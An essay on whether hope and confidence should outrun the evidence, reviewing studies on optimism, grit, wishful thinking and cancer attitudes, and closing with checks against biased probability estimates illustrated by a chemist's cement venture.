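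A common way to score a credence counts success as 1 and failure as 0, and squares the gap between the credence and the result. At a credence of 0.2, the first climber's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If he were certain of falling, his real chance of landing would be 0.1, and his expected penalty would be 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. A climber who cared only about scoring well would therefore make himself certain of falling, because that would make his fall easier to predict. He would then give zero credence to landing, even though he knew he had a 10 per cent chance of it.

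In Greaves's hardest example, a woman called Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and whether they come out depends on what Emily believes. If she believes what she sees, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming out. If she becomes certain that there is *no* child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain and correct about every one of them. She would gain ten perfectly accurate beliefs in exchange for one absurd one. Most people think this trade would be irrational. Greaves found that one version of the theory handled most of her cases well, but no version seemed able to give the intuitive answer here. She concluded that our ordinary idea of rational belief doesn't fit well with choosing beliefs for their consequences, even if accuracy is the only consequence that counts.

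Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein replied in "The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory" (2019) that the theory survives if it respects the difference between beliefs and acts. We act to change the world to suit us, but our beliefs are supposed to fit the world as it is. We should therefore judge a credence by how well it fits the world, and give it no credit for changing the world to make it easier to predict. On this view, Emily should believe the child is there, and the first climber gains nothing by becoming certain that he will fall.

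Both sides can agree that if the first climber had no other way off the mountain, he should take a pill that would raise his credence to 0.9. Taking a pill is an act, and this one would raise his chance of survival from 20 to 55 per cent. His new credence would still be too high. So James was right about what the climber should try to bring about, and Clifford could still say that the evidence did not support the belief. They would disagree much less about the second climber.

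### Resolutions and grit

Berislav Marušić defends confidence on different grounds in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Suppose a smoker resolves to quit, knowing that nine in ten people like her fail. If she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, she can hardly promise her daughter sincerely that she will stop. Marušić answers that whether she smokes is up to her, so she should settle the question by considering her reasons for quitting, as she would decide where to have lunch, rather than by consulting statistics about people like her. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he regards it as bad faith if she merely predicts that she will relapse, because she is then treating her own decision as something that will happen to her.

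This defence covers only what is up to the person, such as whether a smoker lights a cigarette. A campaigner doesn't decide whether parliament passes her bill, so by Marušić's reasoning she might believe, against the evidence of her past campaigns, that she will turn up every week, but not that she will win. Even the smoker can use the statistics, for example when deciding whether to keep an emergency packet in the kitchen. And if Rioux is right that hope is enough for a serious resolution, the smoker can promise to quit while putting her chance of success at one in ten.

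Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul, in "Grit" (2019), write about people who keep going through repeated setbacks. They accept that a rejection or an injury is evidence that such people won't succeed, and they think people often give up because this evidence destroys their confidence. A gritty person needs more evidence than most before she changes her mind. Morton and Paul argue that this can be reasonable as well as useful, within limits, though many displays of grit are unreasonable. Whether it is reasonable depends partly on the circumstances a person usually faces. Someone who has generally done well by persisting has better grounds for a policy of holding out than someone whose early failures have usually been followed by worse ones.

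Ordinary probability theory already supports a good deal of grit. Suppose a novelist gives her book an even chance of being good enough to publish, and publishers reject 80 per cent of the good books they see and 98 per cent of the others. If their decisions are independent, Bayes' theorem lowers her credence to 40 per cent after two rejections, 27 per cent after five and 12 per cent after ten. She would be wrong to despair after two, because publishers reject nearly everything and so each rejection is weak evidence. But if she was still at 50 per cent after ten, Morton and Paul's idea would have to justify it. Their policy can also only slow the fall in her credence. A person who starts a campaign with a 1 per cent chance of success can use it to stay at 1 per cent through a bad month, but not to get to 50.

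### When each person waits for the others

In "The Will to Believe", James applied his argument to groups. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anybody backs him up. If every passenger believed that the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains.

The railway campaign needed sixty people to deliver its leaflets. Suppose a hundred villagers would each help if they expected at least sixty to turn out, and would otherwise stay at home. Whether they all expect a crowd or all expect nobody, they will be right, as the second climber was, because their expectation determines whether they come. Chomsky's warning about assuming hopelessness comes closest to being literally true in this situation.

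But one villager can't bring about the better result by being confident. The climber's confidence affects his own legs, while the villager's has no effect on his neighbours unless they know about it. If he alone expects a crowd, he will end up handing out leaflets outside the station by himself. The village would do better with a pledge to help *if* sixty people sign. Nobody has to believe anything beyond the evidence to sign it, and sixty signatures would give each person evidence that the others will help.

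The villagers may also differ in how many others they must expect before they will come. Suppose ten will come whatever happens, fifty more will come if they expect at least ten others, and the last forty will come if they expect at least sixty. If all this is common knowledge, pessimism can no longer be self-fulfilling, because everyone can work out that the fifty will join the ten and that the last forty will then join them. An organiser may therefore achieve more by finding ten people who will come regardless than by encouraging the other ninety.

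If the villagers all expect a large turnout, their expectation can bring one about, but it can't ensure that the line is saved. On the committee's figures, even a full turnout would add only a twentieth of a percentage point to the line's chances. If all hundred villagers came to believe they had an even chance of saving the line, they would probably all turn up, but they would still be badly wrong about their chances.

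### What people expect optimism to do

Most people seem to share James's faith in optimism. In a 2008 study that Tenney and colleagues describe, David Armor, Cade Massey and Aaron Sackett asked people to advise characters in short stories who were applying for an academic award, investing in a business, having heart surgery or giving a party. They rated the best prediction on a scale from −4 (extremely pessimistic) through 0 (accurate) to +4 (extremely optimistic). People consistently recommended optimism, and recommended more of it when the character had already committed to a course of action or had control over the result.

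Tenney and colleagues used the same stories but told 80 people each character's true chance of success, between 65 and 75 per cent, and asked them what figure the character should believe. When the character needed motivation to work hard, people recommended a belief about eight percentage points too high. When she had important decisions to make, they recommended one only about two points too high, which was not significantly different from the truth. That is roughly the right advice for the first climber, who should have an accurate estimate when deciding and an inflated one when jumping. The advice is easier to give than to follow, because a person can't simply switch beliefs between deciding and acting.

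In a second experiment, Tenney and colleagues told 305 people that a character had a 70 per cent chance of success, and asked what her chance would be if she believed it was higher or lower. When she had control over the result, people thought that believing 85 per cent would raise her chance by 3.4 points and believing 55 per cent would lower it by 9.7, nearly three times as much. By their estimates, a woman who believed 85 per cent would have a chance of only about 73 per cent, so she would be overconfident, like the first climber.

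### Whether optimism delivers it

Confident students get better marks, but this may be because good students have more reason to be confident. To test the effect of confidence itself, Tenney and colleagues tried to change it without changing anything else. They gave people a practice test in guessing ages from photographs, then told them, at random, that they would probably get either 70 or 30 per cent right on the real test. Everyone had a chance to win $50 for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to try. Other people, who could also win money for accuracy, predicted how the two groups would do. Tenney and colleagues then repeated the experiment with mathematics questions, first online and then with students in Berkeley.

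| Test | Score the two groups expected | Score they got | Score observers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessing ages** | 66 and 44 per cent | 43 and 39 per cent | 61 and 47 per cent |
| **Mathematics, online** | 68 and 47 per cent | 45 and 44 per cent | 67 and 55 per cent |
| **Mathematics, Berkeley** | 70 and 57 per cent | 54 and 54 per cent | 76 and 47 per cent |

None of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. In the online tests, the feedback separated the two groups' expectations by about 22 points, but their scores differed by only three points for ages and one for mathematics. An extra point of confidence was therefore worth about a seventh of a point in the ages test and a seventeenth in the mathematics test, compared with half a point for the first climber. The samples were so small that a true difference of eight or nine points could have gone undetected,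 but even that would be less than the 12 to 14 points that observers predicted. In a further mathematics experiment, the less optimistic group did better, by 45 per cent to 38, probably because it happened to include the better mathematicians.

The observers made this mistake even when the researchers told them exactly how optimistic each group had been. In another version, observers saw seven facts about each test-taker, including optimism, age and practice score. According to a summary in The Psychologist, they gave most of these about the right weight but gave optimism far too much.

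Optimism did make people persist longer. In the last of these tests, 310 people looked for Waldo, a small figure hidden in crowded cartoon scenes, and could give up on a picture whenever they liked. The researchers told some that they would probably do better than 75 per cent of people, and others that they would come in the bottom quarter. The optimistic group searched for 15 minutes on average and the pessimistic group for about 12 and a half. Observers had expected the optimistic group to find 8.1 of the 12 Waldos and the pessimistic group 6.1, but they found 5.6 and 5.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tenney and colleagues mention a similar result from an older experiment on 64 undergraduates, in which confident students completed more problems but did not get more of them right.

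Persistence may be what a long campaign lacks. If a reform passes only when somebody keeps asking for it for ten years, people who go on 20 per cent longer could make a real difference, even if no single meeting goes any better. The experiments are modest evidence that people who expect to fail stop earlier. They don't show that anyone needs *false* confidence to continue, since Pettit's kind of resolve might have kept the same people searching. Extra persistence is also worthwhile only if the goal can be reached.

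None of this disproves James's example. Fear may ruin a leap by making the legs tremble, and low expectations don't have that effect on someone guessing ages from photographs or taking a mathematics test. The feedback was also only one sentence about one test. The Psychologist notes that the work doesn't suggest optimism is useless as a general approach to life.

### Fantasies and cancer

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes expecting success from daydreaming about it. In a 1991 study with Thomas Wadden, she followed 25 obese women through a year-long weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost about 12 kilograms more than those who doubted it, but women who daydreamed most positively about being slim lost about 11 kilograms less than those whose daydreams were more negative. In 2002 she and Doris Mayer reported a similar pattern among 83 graduates looking for work.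 Two years after they were first surveyed, graduates who had expected to find a job easily had done better than average, while those who had often fantasised about it had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less.

These studies are small, and their results are correlational. People who expect to succeed often have good reasons to, such as a record of earlier success, so that record may account for part of the apparent benefit of high expectations. Oettingen's explanation for the harm is that a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy the result before they have done the work. If she is right, the mental imaging that Bovens includes in hope can do harm when it contains only the happy ending. Oettingen recommends *mental contrasting*, in which people picture the success they want and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, this made people try harder when their prospects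 were good and let go when they were poor. It is therefore sound advice for choosing among goals, but odd advice for someone who has decided to stick with a 1 per cent chance.

Belief in the power of a good attitude is especially strong when it comes to cancer. James Coyne and colleagues (2007) studied 1,093 people with head and neck cancer who filled in a questionnaire about their emotional well-being when they joined one of two clinical trials. By the end of the study 646 had died, and their emotional state at the start did not predict how long the patients lived. With so many deaths, the study had a good chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter to a patient.

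Experiments on group therapy show a similar pattern. In 1989 David Spiegel and colleagues reported that, among 86 women with advanced breast cancer, those in weekly support groups had lived an average of 37 months, compared with 19 for the others. Pamela Goodwin and colleagues (2001) tried the same kind of therapy in a randomised trial of 235 women. It improved their mood and they reported less pain, but median survival was 17.9 months with the therapy and 17.6 without.

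One result points the other way. Maggie Watson and colleagues (1999) followed 578 women with early breast cancer for five years. A "fighting spirit" made no difference, but women who scored high for helplessness and hopelessness had a moderately higher risk of relapse or death. These women may have been more ill than their records showed, or less likely to keep up with treatment. If the second explanation is right, hopelessness does harm by leading patients to miss appointments, and a gloomy patient who keeps every appointment has little to fear from her gloom. The patient with a 5 per cent chance can therefore still tell her friend that she is doing everything she would do if she believed the treatment would work. The friend should probably stop implying that the patient's attitude will be to blame if it fails.

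### What gloomy messages do

People make the same claim about whole societies in the dispute over climate change. Higgins (2022), in *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature*, quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann, who wrote that "doomism" arguably threatens climate action more than denial does. The novelist Jonathan Franzen, one of the best-known pessimists, said he could run ten thousand scenarios in his head without finding one in which the world kept warming below two degrees. Yet he still saw a strong case for cutting emissions, and he put effort into battles he thought he could win, such as supporting a garden project for homeless people in Santa Cruz. His pessimism seems to have redirected his effort rather than ended it, though a novelist who writes essays about the climate isn't typical of the public.

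Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a gloomy message on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages about the climate or to a passage from *Great Expectations*. The gloomy message, an illustrated "doom and gloom" text, warned that people who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors to come. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and emissions on social media. Finally, they could plant up to eight real trees by searching a page of 60 numbers for each one.

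The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message. It didn't lower average belief or average support for policies, and no message raised belief by more than 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. But the gloomy text reduced policy support among people who already doubted climate change, and it appeared to make people plant fewer trees, a tedious task compared with sharing, which takes a second.

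Three messages besides the gloomy one appeared to reduce tree planting, so gloom may not explain the drop. One of the three asked people to write to a child about what they were doing for the planet, and another invited them to work together. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five other messages increased planting.

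The hopeful message didn't get people to plant more trees either, though it did increase support for climate policies. People who received it read that there was still time to act, and read about past successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer and local protests that had changed policy. Another message, like the villagers' sign-up sheet, showed people how many others shared a view, in this case how many of their compatriots thought climate change was an emergency. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, and it increased planting only after the adjustment for time. But this is a weak test of the group argument, because each tree gets planted whatever anyone else does. The study also measured whether people believed in climate change, not whether they believed that anyone could stop it, so it can't show what happens when people lose confidence in success.

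Results on effort also vary from study to study. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* tested many of the same kinds of message and reports that people became more willing to make an effort after reading about climate change as an immediate, local threat. In the 63-country study, that kind of message reduced tree planting. The type of bad feeling may also matter. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* used the same tree-planting task, and its title separates two emotions that a doom-laden text could easily produce together. A quarter of its participants already had the highest possible score for belief in climate change, so we can learn little from it about doubters.

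O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed that mixed ordinary climate headlines with extreme ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had no special preparation beforehand rated the ordinary headlines 3.3 for manipulativeness and the extreme ones 4.4. For each extra point of manipulativeness people saw in the extreme headlines, their intention to cut their own emissions was 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that doom messages may weaken these intentions.

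Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Half the participants had first watched a video warning them about emotional manipulation in headlines, and they rated the extreme headlines 5.3 for manipulativeness, almost a point higher than the other half did. If seeing a headline as manipulative weakened people's intentions, the intentions of those who watched the video should have been about 0.12 lower. They were very slightly higher, at 3.32 compared with 3.28. Unless the video also encouraged people in some other way, it seems more likely that those who already intended to do little were quicker to call the headlines manipulative. Everyone in the study saw the extreme headlines, so it can't show whether people would have intended to do more without them.

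## How do wishes distort probabilities, and how can one check for it?

Two women with the same cancer each believe they have a 5 per cent chance of living another five years. One found the figure in a survey of 2,000 patients. The other hasn't seen the survey. Her doctor told her 1 per cent, she couldn't bear it, and after a weekend of looking for reasons to think him too pessimistic, she settled on 5. If the survey is sound, both women have the right figure. But the second got hers by wishful thinking, because she would have gone on believing her doctor if his figure hadn't upset her.

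The size of a credence does not show whether it is wishful. A credence of 1 per cent is wishful if the evidence supports one in a million and the person raised it because she wanted to, while a credence of 60 per cent may involve no wishful thinking.

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, Krizan and Windschitl's (2007) review of the experiments, also defines the bias as optimism caused by desire. A roulette player who has bet on red may think red is due because black has come up five times in a row. He is too optimistic, but his wish to win isn't the cause, since he would think red was due even if he had bet on black. Surveys can also leave the cause of optimism unclear. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters and 73 per cent of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Desire may explain this, but what people had heard about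 a candidate may have shaped both their preference and their forecast, and some may have come to support the man they expected to win.

Wanting an outcome can also make it more likely. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder, and she may reasonably allow for that in her forecast. Researchers therefore look for wishful thinking in forecasts of outcomes that people cannot influence.

### How a wish gets into an estimate

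People can't usually believe something just because they want to. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They feel objective because they don't notice that they would have picked different facts if they had wanted a different answer.

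People may find support for what they wish to believe by searching their memories selectively. In experiments that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to think that introverts do better academically and others to think that extraverts do. Students who had heard that introversion helped were quicker to recall behaving like introverts. The wish to have the helpful trait shifted students' views of themselves, but extraverts still rated themselves as much more outgoing than introverts did, whichever claim they had heard.

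People also demand more proof of bad news than of good. In another of Kunda's examples, women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Those who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Among men, heavy and light consumers found the article equally convincing. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they want to be true and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't.

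Small differences in the standards used to judge evidence can add up. Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 5 per cent, or odds of 1:19, and reads eight equally good studies. Four should each double the odds and four should each halve them, so she should finish where she began. But she finds fault with the four unwelcome studies, which lower the odds, and gives each only half its proper weight in log odds. Together they then divide the odds by 4 instead of 16. Even if every fault she found is real, her odds rise to 4:19, a credence of about 17 per cent.

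A wish can also affect when people stop looking for evidence, an idea that Kunda credits to the psychologist Arie Kruglanski. Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave people a test for a made-up enzyme deficiency. Those who believed that their result was bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished, and were more likely to repeat it. Suppose a man wants an operation that only 30 per cent of surgeons would recommend for him. If he consults surgeons one at a time and stops at the first yes, he has an 83 per cent chance of getting one within five visits. Stopping there does him no harm if he counts the refusals too, but he goes wrong if he treats the last opinion as decisive.

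### Pleasant errors

Economists have asked why people hold beliefs that lead to bad decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest in *Optimal Expectations* that people enjoy looking forward to good things, and that the pleasure they get from a little optimism outweighs the harm from the worse decisions it leads to.

Suppose a man has a 30 per cent chance of promotion. Each percentage point by which he overestimates it gives him daydreams worth £10 to him, but also leads him to spend too much in advance. A slight overspend hardly matters, while a large one is ruinous, so suppose the cost in pounds is the square of the error. If he overestimates by *e* points, he gains

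10*e* − *e*²

An error of one point gains him £9, and an error of five gains him the maximum, £25. At ten points he breaks even, and at twenty he loses £200. In this model, a perfectly accurate person misses some pleasure that would cost him little.

The model describes the balance people strike without requiring them to choose their beliefs consciously. It implies that people should become more accurate when mistakes have worse consequences, which an experimenter can test.

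### What happens when experimenters change what people want

In the experiment that began this research, published in 1951, children drew cards from packs after learning how many picture cards each pack contained. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point.

Adults show a smaller effect. Krizan and Windschitl combined 12 samples, with 841 people, and found an effect about as large as if 40 per cent of people predicted a card when they didn't want it and 60 per cent did when they wanted it. The effect seemed strongest when half the cards in the pack were picture cards, but it was still present when only one in ten were.

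When experimenters asked people how *probable* the card was, the effect vanished. The average difference across nine samples, with 286 people in total, was 0.01 standard deviations. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) suggest this is because people often judge the chances realistically and then guess the outcome they want. For example, a child who knows that half the cards are pictures has no reason to favour either guess, so she may choose the one she hopes is right.

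Few experiments have used more lifelike events, and their results are mixed. Krizan and Windschitl found a small average effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. In two experiments on a darts match, the two teams' estimates of the chance that a given side would win differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. In another experiment, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won a guessing game. They showed no bias until they heard that this contestant had won the first round, which suggests that wishes bias people only once they have some evidence.

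Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, suspected that earlier researchers had looked for wishful thinking in the wrong situations, because most had offered people prizes and few had threatened them. In their first experiment, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and people said whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt carried a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. People's answers had no effect on whether they were shocked, and a correct answer could earn them money. They still recognised the dangerous tilt only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the safe one. Three more experiments threatened people with losing money instead of a shock.

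| Task | Participants | Threat | Gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flashed pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4 points |
| One flashed pattern | 221 | Losing 10p or £5 | 17 points |
| Eight flashed patterns | 426 | Losing £1 | 4 points |
| Blue and red dots | 407 | Losing £1 | 8 points |

The average gap was about 8 points. Someone who leans towards "safe" gets more of the safe patterns right and more of the dangerous ones wrong, so the gap is twice the size of the lean. Wishes therefore changed roughly four answers in a hundred. In the shock experiment people also stated how confident they were. On average they put the probability that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6 per cent, when the true rate was 50. So wishes can shift probabilities as well as guesses, though this shift was slight.

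Engelmann and colleagues had worked out beforehand what a person should do if she trades accuracy for peace of mind, as Brunnermeier and Parker suggest. In their model, the gap between her credences in the right answer for safe and for dangerous patterns is

2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here σ is how prone she is to anxiety, *q* is the chance that a dangerous pattern leads to a shock, *Z* is how bad the shock is, and *M* is the prize for accuracy. λ is how hard it is for her to fool herself, which increases as the pattern gets clearer. The gap should therefore shrink when the pattern is clearer or the prize is larger, and grow when the threat is worse.

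The prediction about clarity was right in all four experiments. With the shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2 or 3 for the others. The predictions about money mostly failed. Raising the prize for accuracy up to 200-fold made no significant difference in the first three experiments. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but widened the gap by less than 3 points, which could be chance. A larger prize helped only with the dots, which people could study for up to 40 seconds, and only among those who used the time to look harder. So people seem to give up wishful thinking when they see the evidence more clearly, not simply because it would cost them more money.

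In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same sums of money either as losses or as gains. The bias appeared only with losses, and people were slightly pessimistic with gains.

None of these experiments found that wishes make people treat a 1 per cent chance as an even one. But the experiments lasted only an hour or so and little was at stake, while a patient or a campaigner may spend years choosing what to read. Practice alone may not correct the bias. Massey et al. (2011) asked American football fans to predict results in every week of a 17-week season. The fans overrated their favourite teams as much after four months as after four weeks, even though they found out each week how wrong they had been.

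### Do people ignore bad news about themselves?

Well-known research seems to show a much more general bias. In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering misfortunes such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease, told them the average person's chance of each, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own figure than when it was higher. Sharot concluded that people take in good news and neglect bad news.

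Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argue that this method can make unbiased people look optimistic, partly because it can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman thinks that the average risk of burglary is 30 per cent, and puts her own at 20 because she has a large dog. She then learns that the average is 25. The experimenters classify this as bad news because 25 is more than 20. But the average is lower than she thought, so she sensibly lowers her own figure to about 17, and the experimenters record her as ignoring a warning. The opposite mistake can happen with someone who thinks her risk is unusually high, but the errors don't cancel if more people think their risk is below average than above it.

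Shah and colleagues tested their explanation on pleasant events. People who update wishfully should be optimistic about those too, but if the method is at fault, they should look pessimistic about good things that rarely happen. They did look pessimistic, according to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people commonly revise their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires. Defenders of Sharot's result reply that it still holds after the corrections, and the dispute continues. For now, the experiments that change what people want are better evidence, because they don't depend on knowing what each person ought to have believed about her own life.

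### The median and the tail

In July 1982 the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. The medical literature gave a median survival of eight months after diagnosis. In his essay "The Median Isn't the Message" (1985), Gould says that most people would take this to mean that they would probably be dead in eight months. But half the patients live longer than the median, and some live much longer. Nobody can die before the diagnosis, while a few patients live for many years, so the distribution has a long tail to the right. Gould decided that he had a good chance of being in that tail, because he was 40, his doctors had caught the disease early, and he would get excellent treatment.

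Some invented figures illustrate Gould's method. Suppose that 10 patients in every 100 live for more than five years. If 20 of the 100 are young and diagnosed early, and 8 of the 10 long survivors come from that group, a young patient with an early diagnosis can raise his estimate of his chance of living that long from 10 to 40 per cent without any wishful thinking.

A person who wants to live could easily abuse this method. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, participants learned that half of American marriages end in divorce. Some read about a person with six traits, such as being independent, and others read about a person with the opposite six. Both groups decided that the traits they shared with that person protected a marriage, and on average they put their own chance of divorce at 20 per cent.

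Gould can defend himself against this comparison because doctors used age and stage to predict survival before he fell ill. By the same method, he would have had to expect less than the median if he had been 75 with an advanced tumour. He also counted his attitude in his favour, but studies of emotional state and survival support that much less. He lived another twenty years and died of a different cancer, but this is only weak evidence that he reasoned well, because some patients with a 2 per cent chance of living that long also do.

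### What patients in early trials mean

Patients who join early cancer trials look like a plainer case of wishful thinking. Researchers run phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people, mainly to find a safe dose. Elizabeth Horstmann and colleagues reviewed such trials from 1991 to 2002 and found that tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in about 11 per cent of patients. Yet patients entering early trials often put their own chance of benefit above one half.

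The psychologist Kevin Weinfurt has asked whether these patients are reporting a belief at all. In 2012 he and his colleagues questioned 171 patients who had agreed to join phase I or phase II trials but hadn't yet received the drug. They chose the form of the question at random. The average answer was 64 out of 100 when they asked patients how confident they were that the treatment would control their cancer, but 43 when they asked how many people out of 100 would have their cancer controlled.

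Each patient might have reasons to think her chances are better than other people's. But patients can't all be more likely to benefit than the average patient, and the two groups differed only by chance, so the two averages can't both be accurate. Weinfurt suggests that a patient who says she is 80 per cent sure may be expressing hope or determination, much as a football captain does when he says his team will win. Similarly, people in the card experiments follow their wishes when they predict but the facts when they estimate.

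Whether even 43 per cent is too high depends on what "controlled" means. It looks far too high beside 11 per cent, but in Horstmann's review about another 34 per cent of patients had tumours that stayed stable or shrank a little, so someone who counted those tumours as controlled would be close to right.

To find out whether a patient has understood the trial, a doctor should therefore ask her how many of 100 patients the drug would help, and then what she will do if it fails. If she says 80 per cent but has written her will and chosen a hospice, she is probably hoping. If she refuses to discuss a will or a hospice because she thinks she won't need them, she probably believes the figure, and the doctor should explain the trial again.

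### Reasons to want a low number

People sometimes lower their expectations to protect themselves from disappointment. Krizan and Windschitl describe experiments in which students short of money thought they were more likely to get an extra university bill than richer students did. Other students thought a positive result for a made-up enzyme deficiency more likely when they were told the condition was severe. This "bracing for loss" seems to grow as the news gets closer. Like wishful optimism, it is a distortion, because the students' finances were no evidence of whether they would be billed.

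Despair can also save people work. A man whose friends want him to give up his Saturdays for a campaign can refuse with a clear conscience if the campaign is hopeless, so he may question every hopeful poll and accept every gloomy one. Kunda describes an experiment in which the prospect of effort seems to have affected how people decided how many sports contests to watch before predicting the final rankings. Only those who expected the watching to be hard work relied on the principle that combining several results makes them much more informative, which let them conclude that a few contests would be enough. Kunda allows that they may have thought harder than the others.

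People can also benefit from raising alarm. A charity may raise more money after a frightening forecast, and a scientist's field looks more important if the danger it studies is large. In the dispute over AI, employees who own shares in a laboratory have a reason to find the risk small, and organisations funded by worried donors have a reason to find it large. These incentives don't show that anyone is wrong, but they help identify which estimates to check for bias.

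A forecast doesn't deserve extra trust just because it was painful to make. Pessimists sometimes claim that gloomy people see more clearly, but *Depressive realism* (2012), which combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants in total, found only a very small effect. Depressed people were also somewhat too positive, by about half as much as everyone else.

### Checking an estimate

Telling people to be objective does little good, because they already think they are. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People told only to be fair still found the study they agreed with more convincing. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and they treated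 the two studies much more equally.

A person can also check a probability by asking whether it would change if only the stakes changed. A campaigner might imagine that a party she dislikes was running a campaign with the same polls and budget, and ask what chance she would give it. If she would give it 3 per cent but gives her own campaign 15, she needs to find evidence that accounts for the difference. This is an informal version of what Engelmann and colleagues did, and it is less reliable because she has to imagine not caring.

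**Considering the opposite** can also mean writing down reasons why one's answer might be wrong. In experiments by Asher Koriat and colleagues (1980), people who did this became less overconfident about general knowledge questions. For someone pessimistic about a cause, this means writing down how it might succeed.

Before looking at the evidence, a person should name a finding that would lower her estimate of the chances. According to Kunda, people who learn that they will have to justify their judgement think more carefully, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) provide a rougher test on a larger scale, using large American trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Before 2000, 17 out of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, 2 out of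 25 did. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

One can check for wishful thinking by asking whether one would bet on the claim. A bet makes a vague claim precise, but the prospect of money doesn't remove the bias. Engelmann and colleagues mention a study in which rewards of up to $50 did not make football fans less overoptimistic. In their own experiments, money reduced the bias only when people could respond by gathering more evidence. Bets are also hard to interpret. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people may dislike betting against something they want, whatever they think of its chances. And a person whose savings already depend on a cause has a good reason not to stake more on it.

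**How many assumptions does the probability estimate depend on?** Listing them helps catch convenient ones, but a pessimist can abuse the method by dividing a plan into twenty steps and treating them as independent.

**Has someone without a stake made the estimate?** Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont (2000) asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients entering hospices would live. The doctors overestimated by a factor of about five, and they tended to be less accurate the longer they had known the patient. A doctor who has never met the patient is therefore worth consulting, despite knowing less about her. Outsiders can also share a mistake, like the observers who expected optimism to improve test scores.

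**Is there a stopping rule?** One needs to decide beforehand how much evidence to collect. Joseph Simmons and colleagues (2011) simulated researchers looking for an effect that didn't exist. Those who checked their data after every new pair of participants, starting at ten in each group and giving up at fifty, wrongly found an effect 22 per cent of the time instead of the usual 5. People working for a cause also need a rule for when to give it up, but there is less evidence on how well such rules work, because people can break them.

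### A chemist and her cement

A chemist has spent eight years developing a cement that gives off very little carbon dioxide when it is made. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that builders will be able to buy it at an ordinary price within ten years. Her business partner, who has been offered a better-paid job, thinks the chance is 1 per cent.

They start by imagining different stakes. She supposes that a rival laboratory had produced the same results, and finds she would give its cement an 8 per cent chance. He supposes that the job offer has fallen through, and finds he would say 4 per cent. Neither can point to evidence that would justify returning to the original figures.

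Next they list what has to happen. The cement must survive frost, factories must be able to make it in their existing kilns, regulators must approve it, and the cost must fall by half. They give these steps chances of 50, 50, 60 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Multiplied together, these come to 6 per cent.

Each then argues the opposite side. She thinks of an overlooked reason for failure: insurers may refuse to cover buildings made with a new material even after regulators approve it. She lowers the probability of the third step from 60 to 48 per cent. He thinks of a reason for success, a proposed carbon tax that would make ordinary cement more expensive, and raises the probability of the last step from 40 to 50 per cent. The two changes cancel, so the total stays at 6 per cent.

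They pay two engineers from outside the industry for an opinion, agreeing the fee in advance so that it doesn't depend on the answer. One engineer says 3 per cent and the other says 7 per cent, so the partners settle on 5 per cent.

They would learn little from a bet. At a 5 per cent chance of success, a fair bet on the cement would pay £19 for every £1 staked. But if the cement failed, she would lose the bet and her company would fail too, so she might turn the bet down even if she thought the odds were generous.

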